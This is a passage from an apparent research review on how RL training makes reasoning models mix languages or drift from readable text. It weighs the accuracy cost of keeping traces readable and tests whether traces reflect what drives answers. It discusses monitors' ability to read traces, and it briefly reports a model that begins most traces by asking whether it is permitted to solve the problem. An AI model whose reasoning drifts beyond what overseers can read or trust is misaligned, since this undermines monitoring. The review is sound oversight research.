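| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher and became more common, as the worked example predicts. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* concludes that GRPO gave the mixed responses higher advantages and so reinforced mixing. At step 1,200, however, responses in one language scored higher, and mixing still went on to reach 100%.

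The sample is probably too small to be strong evidence of that reversal. All the percentages and scores are consistent with 128 responses per checkpoint, which would mean that only 18 responses at step 1,200 were in one language. A more serious problem is that the researchers compare each kind of response with the average of all responses at the checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same question. If the model mixed languages more on easier questions, mixed responses would score higher overall without getting higher advantages. Mixing is usually more common on harder questions, so this may not have happened, but the published averages can't rule it out.

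Mixing in such a model may also be a symptom of unstable training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, Dang and Ngo (2025) trained the same starting model with GRPO. In one run, its score on a set of competition problems rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps, then fell below 60% after step 200, when unreadable text and non-English output appeared. In another run, mixed-language output returned as accuracy declined after 150 to 200 steps. Dang and Ngo attribute these problems partly to a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, which often cut the model off before it reached an answer. Instructing the model to reply only in English did not prevent mixing later in training. Both processes can occur, and a rising rate of mixing doesn't by itself show which is at work.

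### Distillation passes the habit on

DeepSeek's distilled models learned to reason from R1's traces, without undergoing RLVR themselves. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the models they started from, using the same logic puzzles and entropy measure as in their other tests.

| Distilled model | Average entropy before distillation | Average entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
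| R1-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| R1-70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The largest increase in entropy was for R1-70B on Arabic prompts, from 0.08 to 0.51, but R1-32B's entropy on Chinese prompts fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

This agrees with the Luxembourg result that fine-tuning teaches the languages in its examples, but copying can't fully explain the mixing, because all three students mixed more than their teacher, R1, whose average entropy on these puzzles was 0.15. Wang and colleagues suggest that the distillation data were mostly in English and Chinese, which would have taught the students to reason at length in those languages but not in Arabic or French. DeepSeek has not published the language breakdown needed to check this. Trace length may also matter, since distillation teaches a model to write much longer reasoning, which gives it more opportunities to switch languages.

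### What the hidden layers show

Training changes a model's internal computation as well as its output, and Wang and colleagues looked for the source of language mixing in that computation. They used a method called the logit lens. At its last layer, a language model converts its internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes. The logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers, as if the model had to choose a token there. The researchers recorded the script (Latin, Arabic, Devanagari and so on) of the top-scoring token at each layer and averaged the results over the puzzles.

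When R1-70B received Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated its hidden layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose and the share of Devanagari fell in both the hidden layers and the written traces. The table gives the correlations between the two across the seven difficulty levels.

| Prompt language and script | R1-70B | R1-32B | R1-14B |
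| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic prompts, Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| Arabic prompts, Latin script | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hindi prompts, Devanagari script | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Hindi prompts, Latin script | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the scripts a model prefers internally. The correlations are weak evidence that this preference causes the mixing. Each is calculated from only seven points, one for each difficulty level, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The length of the trace, for example, would probably also correlate with the Latin share of the hidden layers. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the two R1-70B figures for Arabic prompts are below that. Some agreement between the hidden layers and the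 output is also inevitable, because the top token at the last layer is the model's prediction of what to write next.

A more informative test would hold difficulty fixed and check whether puzzles with more Latin script in the hidden layers also have more Latin script in the trace. An even better test would change the internal representation and check whether the language of the trace changes with it. Wang and colleagues mention steering a model's representations as future work, and say they did not link the preference to any stage of training.

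The descriptive result is still useful to overseers. R1-70B seems to produce Hindi text as the last step of a computation whose intermediate states are closer to Latin-script words, most likely English ones. If so, switching to English may need only a small change in the late layers, which would help explain why rewarding correct answers can cause the switch so quickly.

### A theory of drift

The experiments so far concern movement between human languages. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask when training can move a model away from human language altogether. They treat human language as a probability distribution P over the reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt x. A model π has a distribution of its own. Drift is the distance between the two, averaged over prompts:

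LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible texts of P × ln(P/π). Suppose people phrase a step in one of two ways, equally often. If the model uses the phrasings 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If it uses the rarer phrasing only one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 2.76, and if it never uses it, the divergence is infinite. The measure penalises a model for dropping things that people write. Both phrasings may be good English, so a high divergence does not necessarily mean that the model's text is hard to read.

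The proofs need some assumptions. Vocabulary and text length are finite, and human language and every trained model give each possible text some probability, however tiny. The reward is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. An RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. A supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence whose fit to the training examples, reasoning included, never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller then prove three theorems:

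- For any starting model, there are RLVR runs that end with as much drift as you like.
- Every supervised fine-tuning run from a given model on given data stays below some fixed, finite amount of drift.
- Whatever limit one sets on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum expected reward.

The proof about RLVR constructs an example. For each prompt, it pairs the reasoning that people would be least likely to write with the best answer. It then blends this strange version with the starting model, giving the strange version more and more weight. The expected reward never falls below its starting value, because the answers are at least as good, while the drift grows without limit. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this because its examples specify the reasoning too, so a model that stopped producing anything like them would fit them worse.

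### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about RLVR proves that a run with unlimited drift exists, but not that ordinary training would ever find it. The model in the proof writes gibberish and still gets the answer right, but on a hard problem a real model needs its written steps, so it can't swap them for arbitrary text. Real training also moves in small steps from where the model already is. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR makes drift possible but isn't enough to cause it, and they cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

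Developers may also penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, and the theorem leaves out this penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used one to train R1-Zero, but gave it a small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Such a penalty slows drift without tying the model to its original language.

The limit on drift from fine-tuning is finite but can still be very large. It also depends on the training examples. If they come from a model whose language has already drifted, fine-tuning will teach that drift. Sullivan and Koller accept that a fine-tuning run may cause more drift than an RLVR run on the same task.

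The theorem about reward has the most worrying implication, since the paper takes it to suggest that developers can't keep traces monitorable without giving up performance. The proof gives much weaker grounds for concern. To earn the maximum reward, a model must always give its best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the model's drift is infinite by the definition above, even if it reasons entirely in plain English.

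A limit on drift can also reduce accuracy very little. Suppose people answer a two-choice question correctly half the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but chooses its answer better. The calculation is the same as for the two phrasings. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of 2.76, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of 6.2. A developer who capped drift at 6.2 would lose one correct answer in a million, and the cap would not require any change to the reasoning.

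Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model writes human-like reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, it must be using the words in a new sense, since that reasoning normally leads to a wrong answer. But the model could also write correct reasoning that people would rarely think of but can follow once they see it. The definition counts this as drift, even though a monitor would understand it.

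The theorem doesn't establish how much reward is lost in practice when a limit is imposed, so this has to be measured. When Li and colleagues in Luxembourg added a reward for using the target language, 99.8% of traces stayed in that language and accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.5% without the added reward. Other experiments have found a larger loss. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that it is unclear whether switching between human languages counts as drift in the theory's sense, because bilingual people do it too.

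### Experiments on new tasks

If RLVR only permits drift, something else must cause it. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning something new. A model that has to discover a method may come up with new ways of writing along the way, whereas one that can already solve the task only needs to become more reliable and can keep its usual wording.

They tested this on three small pretrained models with grade-school maths problems, training each with RLVR and, separately, with fine-tuning on written solutions. They repeated each kind of training five times from different random seeds. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through. Three other small models then tried to guess the trace's final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. In the table, a negative gap means the RLVR traces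 were harder to follow than the fine-tuned ones.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility gap for other models | Legibility gap for sibling runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, showed almost no gap, and much of its training went into learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any problems at first, and their RLVR traces were harder to follow. The pattern held when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy alone don't explain it.

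This supports the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than its head start. The drift was also mild. In one RLVR trace the model calls a $100 grooming bill the cost of the dog, and in another it writes "2 - 25 = 23", but a person can follow both traces and spot the mistakes.

The test may partly measure something other than legibility, because RLVR traces in the paper's examples often restate the problem's facts before calculating anything. A reader who sees only the first half of such a trace will guess badly, even if every sentence is clear.

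For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the three outside models that read each trace with the other four runs of the same model and training method. Llama and Gemma runs trained with RLVR were worse at interpreting each other's traces than the fine-tuned runs were, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen's RLVR runs were better at it. If the Llama and Gemma result carries over to large models, a developer can't assume that a second model trained on the same tasks will be able to interpret the first one's reasoning. The developer would need to test it as a monitor on traces from the model it is meant to oversee.

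## Controlled experiments: what it costs to keep reasoning in a readable language

Researchers test how keeping reasoning readable affects accuracy by making a model reason in a chosen language and comparing its accuracy with and without the restriction. Some block the tokens of other languages while the model writes, some reward the chosen language during training, and some rely on a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning. Their results range from large losses of accuracy to gains.

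### Blocking tokens during generation

The Pennsylvania group kept QwQ-32B-Preview writing in Chinese by removing English tokens from its options at every step, so it had to use the best remaining token. A model about to write "undefined" would have to write 未定义 or 无意义 instead. The researchers did not remove mathematical notation.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports that preventing a model from switching languages cut its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). The unrestricted model solved 90.6% of the 500 problems, and the restricted model solved 28 fewer. The unrestricted model had switched languages on 387 problems, so it could usually get the answer right without English.

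A model trained to reason only in Chinese would probably lose less than the 5.6 points. QwQ-32B-Preview learned to reason with English words available, and the researchers blocked those words only after training. Training under the restriction might have taught it good Chinese wording for the same steps. The researchers acknowledge that this hard blocking may itself reduce accuracy.

On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank maths questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction helped, and the model did better when held to Chinese than when it could mix languages. The researchers' explanation is that the model met such problems mostly in Chinese during pretraining and so solves them better in Chinese, but still switches to English out of a habit that helps on other problems. Its scores without any restriction fit this. It solved 87.7% of the Gaokao questions when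 asked in Chinese and 84.3% when asked in English, whereas on MATH500 it scored two points higher in English.

For an overseer who reads English, the reverse restriction, blocking Chinese tokens on English prompts, is more relevant. The model used Chinese on only 3 of the 500 English problems. It always picked the top-scoring token, so blocking Chinese should leave its text on the other 497 unchanged, and accuracy would fall by at most 0.6 points.

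The Pennsylvania group also tested whether individual language switches help. At a given point in a trace, they let the model continue once with a switch and once without, and compared the final answers. The model had made some of these switches itself, and the researchers forced the rest at points where both languages were likely. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was right at 1,699 of the 2,144 points in the MATH500 test data. It turned a wrong answer into a right one at 241 points and a right answer into a wrong one at 204.

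Helpful and harmful language switches nearly balance, so a model that could tell them apart should do better than one that always mixes languages or never does. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from QwQ's internal activations whether a switch would help or harm. While QwQ was writing, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced ones it classed as helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random splits of the problems.

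These gains are small. Each of the five splits tests about 24 Gaokao Cloze problems, so 2.92 points is only three or four extra correct answers across all five. On another 30 contest problems, the probe's gain of 3.33 points came from a single problem. The probe also makes traces less readable for anyone who knows only one of the languages. Even on the Gaokao questions, where Chinese works better, about two thirds of its interventions pushed the model towards English.

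Wang and colleagues blocked whole scripts instead of languages, using the logic puzzles from their study of language mixing. Forcing traces into Latin script raised accuracy on the Hindi puzzles by a relative 44% to 115%, while forcing the model to use the native script of the question gave the worst results. These models' hidden layers already lean towards Latin-script words, and the Latin-script traces were most likely in English, although the restriction also allowed French or romanised Hindi. If they were in English, the restriction made the model more accurate and its traces easier for an English-speaking developer to read, but the person who asked the question in Hindi could no longer follow them.

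### DeepSeek's language reward

Blocking tokens acts on a finished model. A language consistency reward instead changes which traces a model tends to write. DeepSeek's version, as given in *DeepSeek-R1*, is a simple proportion:

language reward = number of words in the target language ÷ number of words in the trace

A trace of 400 words with 380 in the target language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this number directly to the model's other rewards.

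This small addition can have a large effect under GRPO. When all four attempts at a question are correct, a reward for answers alone gives no training signal, so the whole signal comes from the language reward. Suppose the four traces earn language rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is 0.025 here, giving advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages that separate right answers from wrong ones.

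The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the R1 paper, compares training a model with and without the language-consistency reward. DeepSeek used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is far smaller than R1 but had learned from the same kind of starting data and also began to mix languages during reinforcement learning. Its language consistency declined steadily over training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, was about the same in both runs, while accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was slightly lower with the reward.

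DeepSeek published these results as curves and gave no figure for the loss. The coding chart's scale runs only from 38% to 50%, so the gap can't be very large. The consistency chart starts at 0.86, which suggests that even the run without the reward kept most of its words in the target language. The experiment therefore shows the effect on accuracy of removing a modest amount of mixing from a small model. Other papers, including the Pennsylvania group's, cite it as evidence that discouraging mixing made R1 itself less accurate, but DeepSeek did not test that. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the loss because people prefer traces they can read.

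### What a word count misses

The formula depends only on which language each word belongs to. The score would be 0.95 whether the twenty foreign words in the example were technical terms scattered over the trace or one unbroken passage containing the step that matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which describes training a model to reason in Greek, makes a similar point. A ratio for the whole trace can't reveal a passage in another language in the middle, so the paper uses hand labels for the language of every sentence in about 150 traces per condition.

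The formula also gives a full score to English words that make no sense together, so a trace made up of phrases like "synergy customizing illusions" would score 1.00. A language reward can stop a model from switching to Chinese, but it doesn't directly discourage language drift within English.

Reasoning can be in the right language and still be hard to interpret. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained at the Japanese company CyberAgent to reason in Japanese, partly through a reward for Japanese traces. The model opened 643 of 758 traces (84.8%) with some version of the question "Am I permitted to solve this?", although nobody had asked it to do so. The question appeared at the start of the traces for every AIME problem but for only 31% of the problems in one coding test. Jinnai considers it a by-product of reinforcement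 learning, which probably reinforced it on maths and science questions.

A Japanese reader would understand the sentence but could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example that the model was worried about its instructions. An automated monitor told to look for signs of a model thinking about its limits might flag nearly every maths problem.

### Training that reports gains in both

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, report improving both language consistency and accuracy. They trained the M-Thinker models from existing reasoning models, using maths questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Their language reward is much stricter than DeepSeek's. If a language detector finds any language other than the question's in the trace or the answer, the attempt gets −1, even if the answer is right.

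They also reward correct attempts for following the model's own English reasoning. For each question, they keep a correct trace that the model wrote for the English version. A second AI model, DeepSeek-V3, then scores the new trace from 0 to 1 on how many of the English trace's intermediate results reappear in it. They hope to carry methods that already work in English over to Japanese or Thai. Because this reward depends on the trace's content as well as its language, it is closer than a pure language reward to the direct training of traces that the Frontier Model Forum advises against.

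The table shows the total reward for four possible attempts at a Korean question under DeepSeek's formula, a milder one that Zhang and colleagues took from the French company Mistral for comparison, and M-Thinker's. A correct answer is assumed to be worth 1 in DeepSeek's scheme, and the reward for formatting is left out.

| Attempt at a Korean question | DeepSeek | Mistral-style | M-Thinker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
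| Right answer, reasoning in Korean | 2 | 1.0 | 1 to 2 |
| Right answer, reasoning in English | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning in Korean | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, reasoning in English | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, seven in English with the right answer and one in Korean with the wrong answer. Under the Mistral-style reward, the Korean attempt has an advantage of about −2.6, so the model becomes less likely to reason in Korean. Under M-Thinker's reward, the Korean attempt's advantage is about +2.6. Under DeepSeek's, all eight attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

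The experimental results largely matched this calculation. Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned and answered in Korean on less than 1% of Korean questions. After training, the rate was 0% with the Mistral-style reward and 98.7% with M-Thinker's. In French, the rate started at 31%, and both rewards raised it to more than 99%.

These are that model's averages over ten languages on MMATH, a set of 374 maths problems. "Both at once" is the share of responses that are correct and entirely in the language of the question.

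| Model or training | Consistent language | Right answer | Both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| Reward for answers only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-style reward | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 95.5% | 65.0% | 63.3% |

M-Thinker does better than the original model in every column. But the original model had not had the extra training, so this comparison combines the gain from more maths practice with the loss from the language rule. The model trained only on answers is a better baseline, because it started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same data as M-Thinker's first round. After that round, M-Thinker was about six and a half points less accurate than the answers-only model. A second round nearly closed the gap, but the answers-only model was not given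 a second round.

An experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of the language rule more cleanly. Trained with all of M-Thinker's rewards, the model answered 39.9% of questions correctly. With only the language reward removed, it answered 50.5% correctly and used English for every question in the five training languages. The rule lowered this model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. M-Thinker is good evidence that further training can offset the accuracy lost by keeping traces readable, but it doesn't show that keeping them readable has no effect on accuracy.

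The traces are also less consistent than the automatic scores indicate. Zhang and colleagues had people check 20 responses per language, and these checkers found language mixing in 29% of the smaller model's responses and 7% of the larger one's. For the five training languages, the language detector had passed 99.5% of the smaller model's responses, but the checkers found mixing in 31%. Over half of the Thai responses were mixed. Zhang and colleagues think the detector is reliable enough to train with, since the larger model did much better. However, the same detector produced both the reward and the main consistency scores, and a model trained on that reward may keep the foreign words the detector misses.

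### A reward needs something to reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes shows. Jinnai tried a language reward on Qwen-3-8B after briefly fine-tuning it on Japanese reasoning. After 4,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. After 15,000 steps it was still 6, all on tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese. Another version of the model, given extra pretraining on a large amount of Japanese text, switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

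That version reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, including those with English instructions. The test counted a trace as Japanese if it contained even one Japanese hiragana character, but sample traces were Japanese throughout. The model's accuracy was competitive with that of English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks, but lower on the Japanese versions of two maths and science tests. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training tasks were in English.

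Reasoning in Japanese did not improve the model's results on Japanese culture either. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, compared with 88.3% for the model it was trained from, and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, compared with 97.9%. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai attributes the drop to training on maths and code rather than to the language.

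*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) agrees that a language reward works only if the model already uses the target language sometimes, and finds that Qwen3's base models do. It tested one reward for reasoning in English and another for reasoning in the language of the prompt, and both worked. When each model was trained on one language, models given the first reward reasoned in English in 90.7% of attempts, and models given the second reasoned in their training language in 94.9%.

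When prompted in languages that were not in the training data, models rewarded for English still reasoned in it about 90% of the time. Models trained to reason in one other language were much less predictable, using their training language in 51% of attempts, the prompt's language in 35% and English in 9%. A developer who trains a model to reason in Thai for Thai users could therefore find that it also reasons in Thai when answering Turkish questions, and neither the user nor the developer's staff may be able to read that reasoning. Models trained on several languages at once avoided this problem and reasoned in the prompt's language even when it was not in the training data.

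The researchers also found that native-language reasoning reduced accuracy less than in earlier studies, which mostly tested models without sustained training in it. They think the loss may be acceptable where such reasoning matters.

### Asking the model to use the user's language

Prompting requires the fewest resources of any method and is the only one available to most users. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on six open-weight models using XReasoning, a benchmark with 370 questions in each of 11 languages. The questions range from grade-school maths to AIME problems and graduate-level science. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to translate the harder ones from English.

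The researchers first instructed the models to think in a given language. On AIME problems, R1-Distill-32B did so only 46% of the time on average, and its compliance varied widely between languages. The table shows which languages it used when told to reason in the language of the question.

| Language of question and instruction | Traces in that language | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 100% | none |
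| Russian | 99.8% | none |
| German | 96.4% | English, 1.7% |
| Chinese | 91.4% | unidentified, 8.1% |
| Thai | 41.7% | Chinese, 35.7% |
| Swahili | 25.0% | English, 75.0% |
| Japanese | 8.8% | Chinese, 80.2% |
| French | 3.3% | English, 96.7% |

French has far more training text than Thai or Swahili, so the amount of text can't explain these results by itself. In the Japanese and Thai rows, the model often fell back on Chinese, so a developer whose staff read English can't assume that a model will switch to English when it fails to use the user's language.

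Qi and colleagues almost completely solved that problem by explicitly asking the model to think in English. It then did so for every question in ten of the eleven languages and for 93% of the Chinese questions.

To make the models reason in other languages, the researchers had to write the start of the trace themselves. For Japanese, they began it with the Japanese for "By request, I will start thinking in Japanese", and the model continued from this text as if it were its own. The method raised compliance to above 80% for every model on every group of questions, but it usually lowered accuracy.

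| Model and questions | In requested language: instruction only | In requested language: trace started for the model | Accuracy: instruction only | Accuracy: trace started for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B, AIME | 48.5% | 90.7% | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| R1-32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-32B, graduate science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-32B, grade-school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
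| Skywork-32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-32B, grade-school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. On AIME, larger models did lose a smaller share of their accuracy, about a third for the two largest compared with about half for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model. But Skywork-32B had the largest drop on AIME in percentage points, because it started with the highest accuracy. On the science questions, the larger Skywork model lost more than the smaller one by both measures.

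*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used a gentler prompt, starting each of the model's responses with a single word such as "Okay," for English, "D'accord," for French or "Sawa," for Swahili. All the reasoning then matched the user's language, except in Swahili, with only a minor loss of accuracy. The loss may have been smaller than in the AIME figures because these were grade-school problems, on which Qi and colleagues also found little or no loss with their largest models. The model had also been trained with a special version of GRPO, which may have made it easier to steer.

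Other prompts have reduced accuracy more. *LANG* (2026) reports that having a small Qwen model begin by restating the question in the target language raised consistency on MMATH from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on the 7-billion-parameter model that became M-Thinker, consistency roughly doubled to 54%, but accuracy fell from 58.6% to 48.3%. Training the same model made it far more consistent and kept its accuracy at or above the starting level. *LANG* also uses training, giving the model hints in the relevant language along with a consistency reward. This raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent by 24.1% on MMATH, compared with GRPO plus a consistency reward alone.

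Light fine-tuning falls between prompting and this heavier training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-7B on 100 or 250 worked maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made the model more likely to reason in the requested language, but its accuracy still fell. A model can learn which language to use from a hundred examples, but it probably can't learn to do competition maths in Telugu from so few if it has rarely seen any.

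### Why the measured costs differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of language. M-Thinker's results allow a fairly direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions with and without the rule about language. The version without the rule, trained only on answers, responded in English to every question that was not in English or Chinese. The table compares its accuracy with M-Thinker's after one round.

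| Language of question | Answers-only training | M-Thinker, one round | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 63.6% | 64.0% | +0.4 |
| English | 69.2% | 67.9% | −1.3 |
| Portuguese | 66.8% | 64.5% | −2.3 |
| Spanish | 64.2% | 60.8% | −3.4 |
| French | 65.7% | 60.6% | −5.1 |
| Arabic | 63.3% | 54.8% | −8.5 |
| Vietnamese | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Thai | 65.8% | 54.7% | −11.1 |
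| Japanese | 66.1% | 53.9% | −12.2 |
| Korean | 65.2% | 52.2% | −13.0 |

Reasoning in Chinese or English barely lowered accuracy, Portuguese or Spanish lowered it a little, and Thai, Japanese or Korean lowered it by more than ten points. The language rule probably lowers accuracy more than these differences suggest, because M-Thinker was also trained with the reward for following good English reasoning, which improved accuracy in the smaller model. The Arabic figure is low for another reason too, as about 15% of M-Thinker's Arabic responses still failed the language check.

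The ranking depends on how well this model can reason in each language, and most of its practice at long reasoning was in English and Chinese. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the ranking, since Japanese has a great deal and still came near the bottom. The model's reasoning ability in each language also explains the Gaokao result, where Chinese was the stronger language for the problems, and the Hindi puzzles, where the restriction moved the model from a weak language to a strong one. Restricting a model to its best language for a task can raise accuracy, while restricting it to a weaker one usually lowers it.

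Accuracy and compliance also depend on how difficult the problems are. Two of the smallest accuracy losses from prompting were measured on grade-school maths, where even a weaker language is good enough. Harder problems reveal the difference in accuracy between languages, and they also make the model less likely to comply. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on Chinese maths problems. The model seldom reasoned in Chinese at any level of difficulty, but it gave 77.6% of its final answers in Chinese on easy problems and only 13.9% on medium ones. A developer who tests language control on easy questions will overestimate how well it works on difficult ones, where monitors most need the reasoning trace.

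Training explains some of the differences between these results. Blocking tokens and starting the trace for the model both force it to work in a way it never trained for, and both can reduce accuracy substantially. Sustained training lets the model adapt, which is presumably why the Luxembourg group's language reward barely reduced accuracy and why M-Thinker's accuracy rose again in its second round of training.

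These results are encouraging for a laboratory whose staff and monitors read English. Models already reason in English on English prompts. When prompted in other languages, they usually reason in English if asked, and tend to be more accurate when they do. Keeping their traces in English should therefore do little harm to performance, and may improve results for users who write in languages the models handle less well. A laboratory whose staff and monitors read Chinese is in nearly as good a position with models trained heavily on Chinese.

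The tradeoff mainly affects people who want to check a model's reasoning in a language it reasons in poorly. They must accept either less accurate answers or an English trace they can't read, and the tradeoff is probably worst for low-resource languages. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, adding a language consistency reward to training reduced accuracy most in those languages. There is less evidence for them than for Japanese or French, since none of M-Thinker's ten languages has as little text available as Yoruba.

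It is unclear how well these figures apply to the latest models, because the training experiments used models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger and much better at languages. If the performance loss depends on how much worse a model is in the required language than in its best one, the loss should shrink as that gap narrows. Developers can also lose less performance by letting a model reason in English and translate the result, instead of making it reason in the user's language. Zhang and colleagues describe this as standard industry practice for answering multilingual questions.

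## Perturbation tests: whether reasoning in other languages reflects what drives the answer

Translating a trace helps an overseer only if the trace reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they change the trace or the prompt and check how the model responds. They developed these tests mostly in English, and several groups have recently repeated them in other languages.

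### Three ways to interfere

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and throws away 5 broken pens. A model writes 12 × 8 = 96, then 96 − 5 = 91, and answers 91.

In a truncation test, researchers delete part of the trace, such as the second step, and make the model answer at once. If it still answers 91, it didn't need to write that step. It may have done the subtraction internally or remembered the answer from having seen the problem before.

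In an error-injection test, researchers change the last line of the trace to 96 − 5 = 81. If the model answers 81, the written line affected the answer, although the model may just be copying the last number it sees. If it answers 91, it may have ignored the trace or read it closely and corrected the mistake. The test gives the same result in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from it which one happened.

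In a hint test, researchers add a false clue to the prompt instead of editing the trace. For example, they might add a note that the answer is 81. If the model switches to 81, they check whether its trace mentions the note. This can reveal a cause that the trace leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the steps in the trace affected the answer.

### Truncation and errors in eleven languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the first two tests on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in 11 languages. They used models distilled from R1 and two Qwen3 models, and supplied the opening of each trace in the language of the question. For error injection, they changed a number in the trace's last sentence. The table shows how often four of the distilled models then gave the planted number as their answer.

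| Language | R1-7B | R1-14B | R1-32B | R1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 56% | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| German | 57% | 50% | 43% | 26% |
| French | 46% | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese | 71% | 54% | 59% | 7% |
| Japanese | 62% | 63% | 57% | 31% |
| Thai | 59% | 62% | 61% | 56% |
| Swahili | 53% | 59% | 60% | 53% |
| Telugu | 51% | 28% | 40% | 49% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English. This pattern is clear in only two models, R1-14B and R1-32B, both built on Qwen2.5. The planted errors cut R1-32B's accuracy by 16 points in English and by 56 to 67 points in eight of the other ten languages. But R1-7B adopted the wrong number about as often in English as in German, and R1-70B adopted it least in Chinese.

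The truncation results support the conclusion less strongly. When the last third of the trace was removed, R1-32B lost 27% of its accuracy in English, 35% in German, 26% in French and 16% in Chinese. In Telugu its accuracy rose from about 18% to 40%, presumably because many of the Telugu traces went wrong or got stuck in a loop towards the end.

Even the clear English result could mean either that R1-32B relies less on its English traces or that it is better at detecting a wrong number in them. Better error detection would help an overseer, but the test counts it as lower faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be correcting errors, and that some may have memorised the answers.

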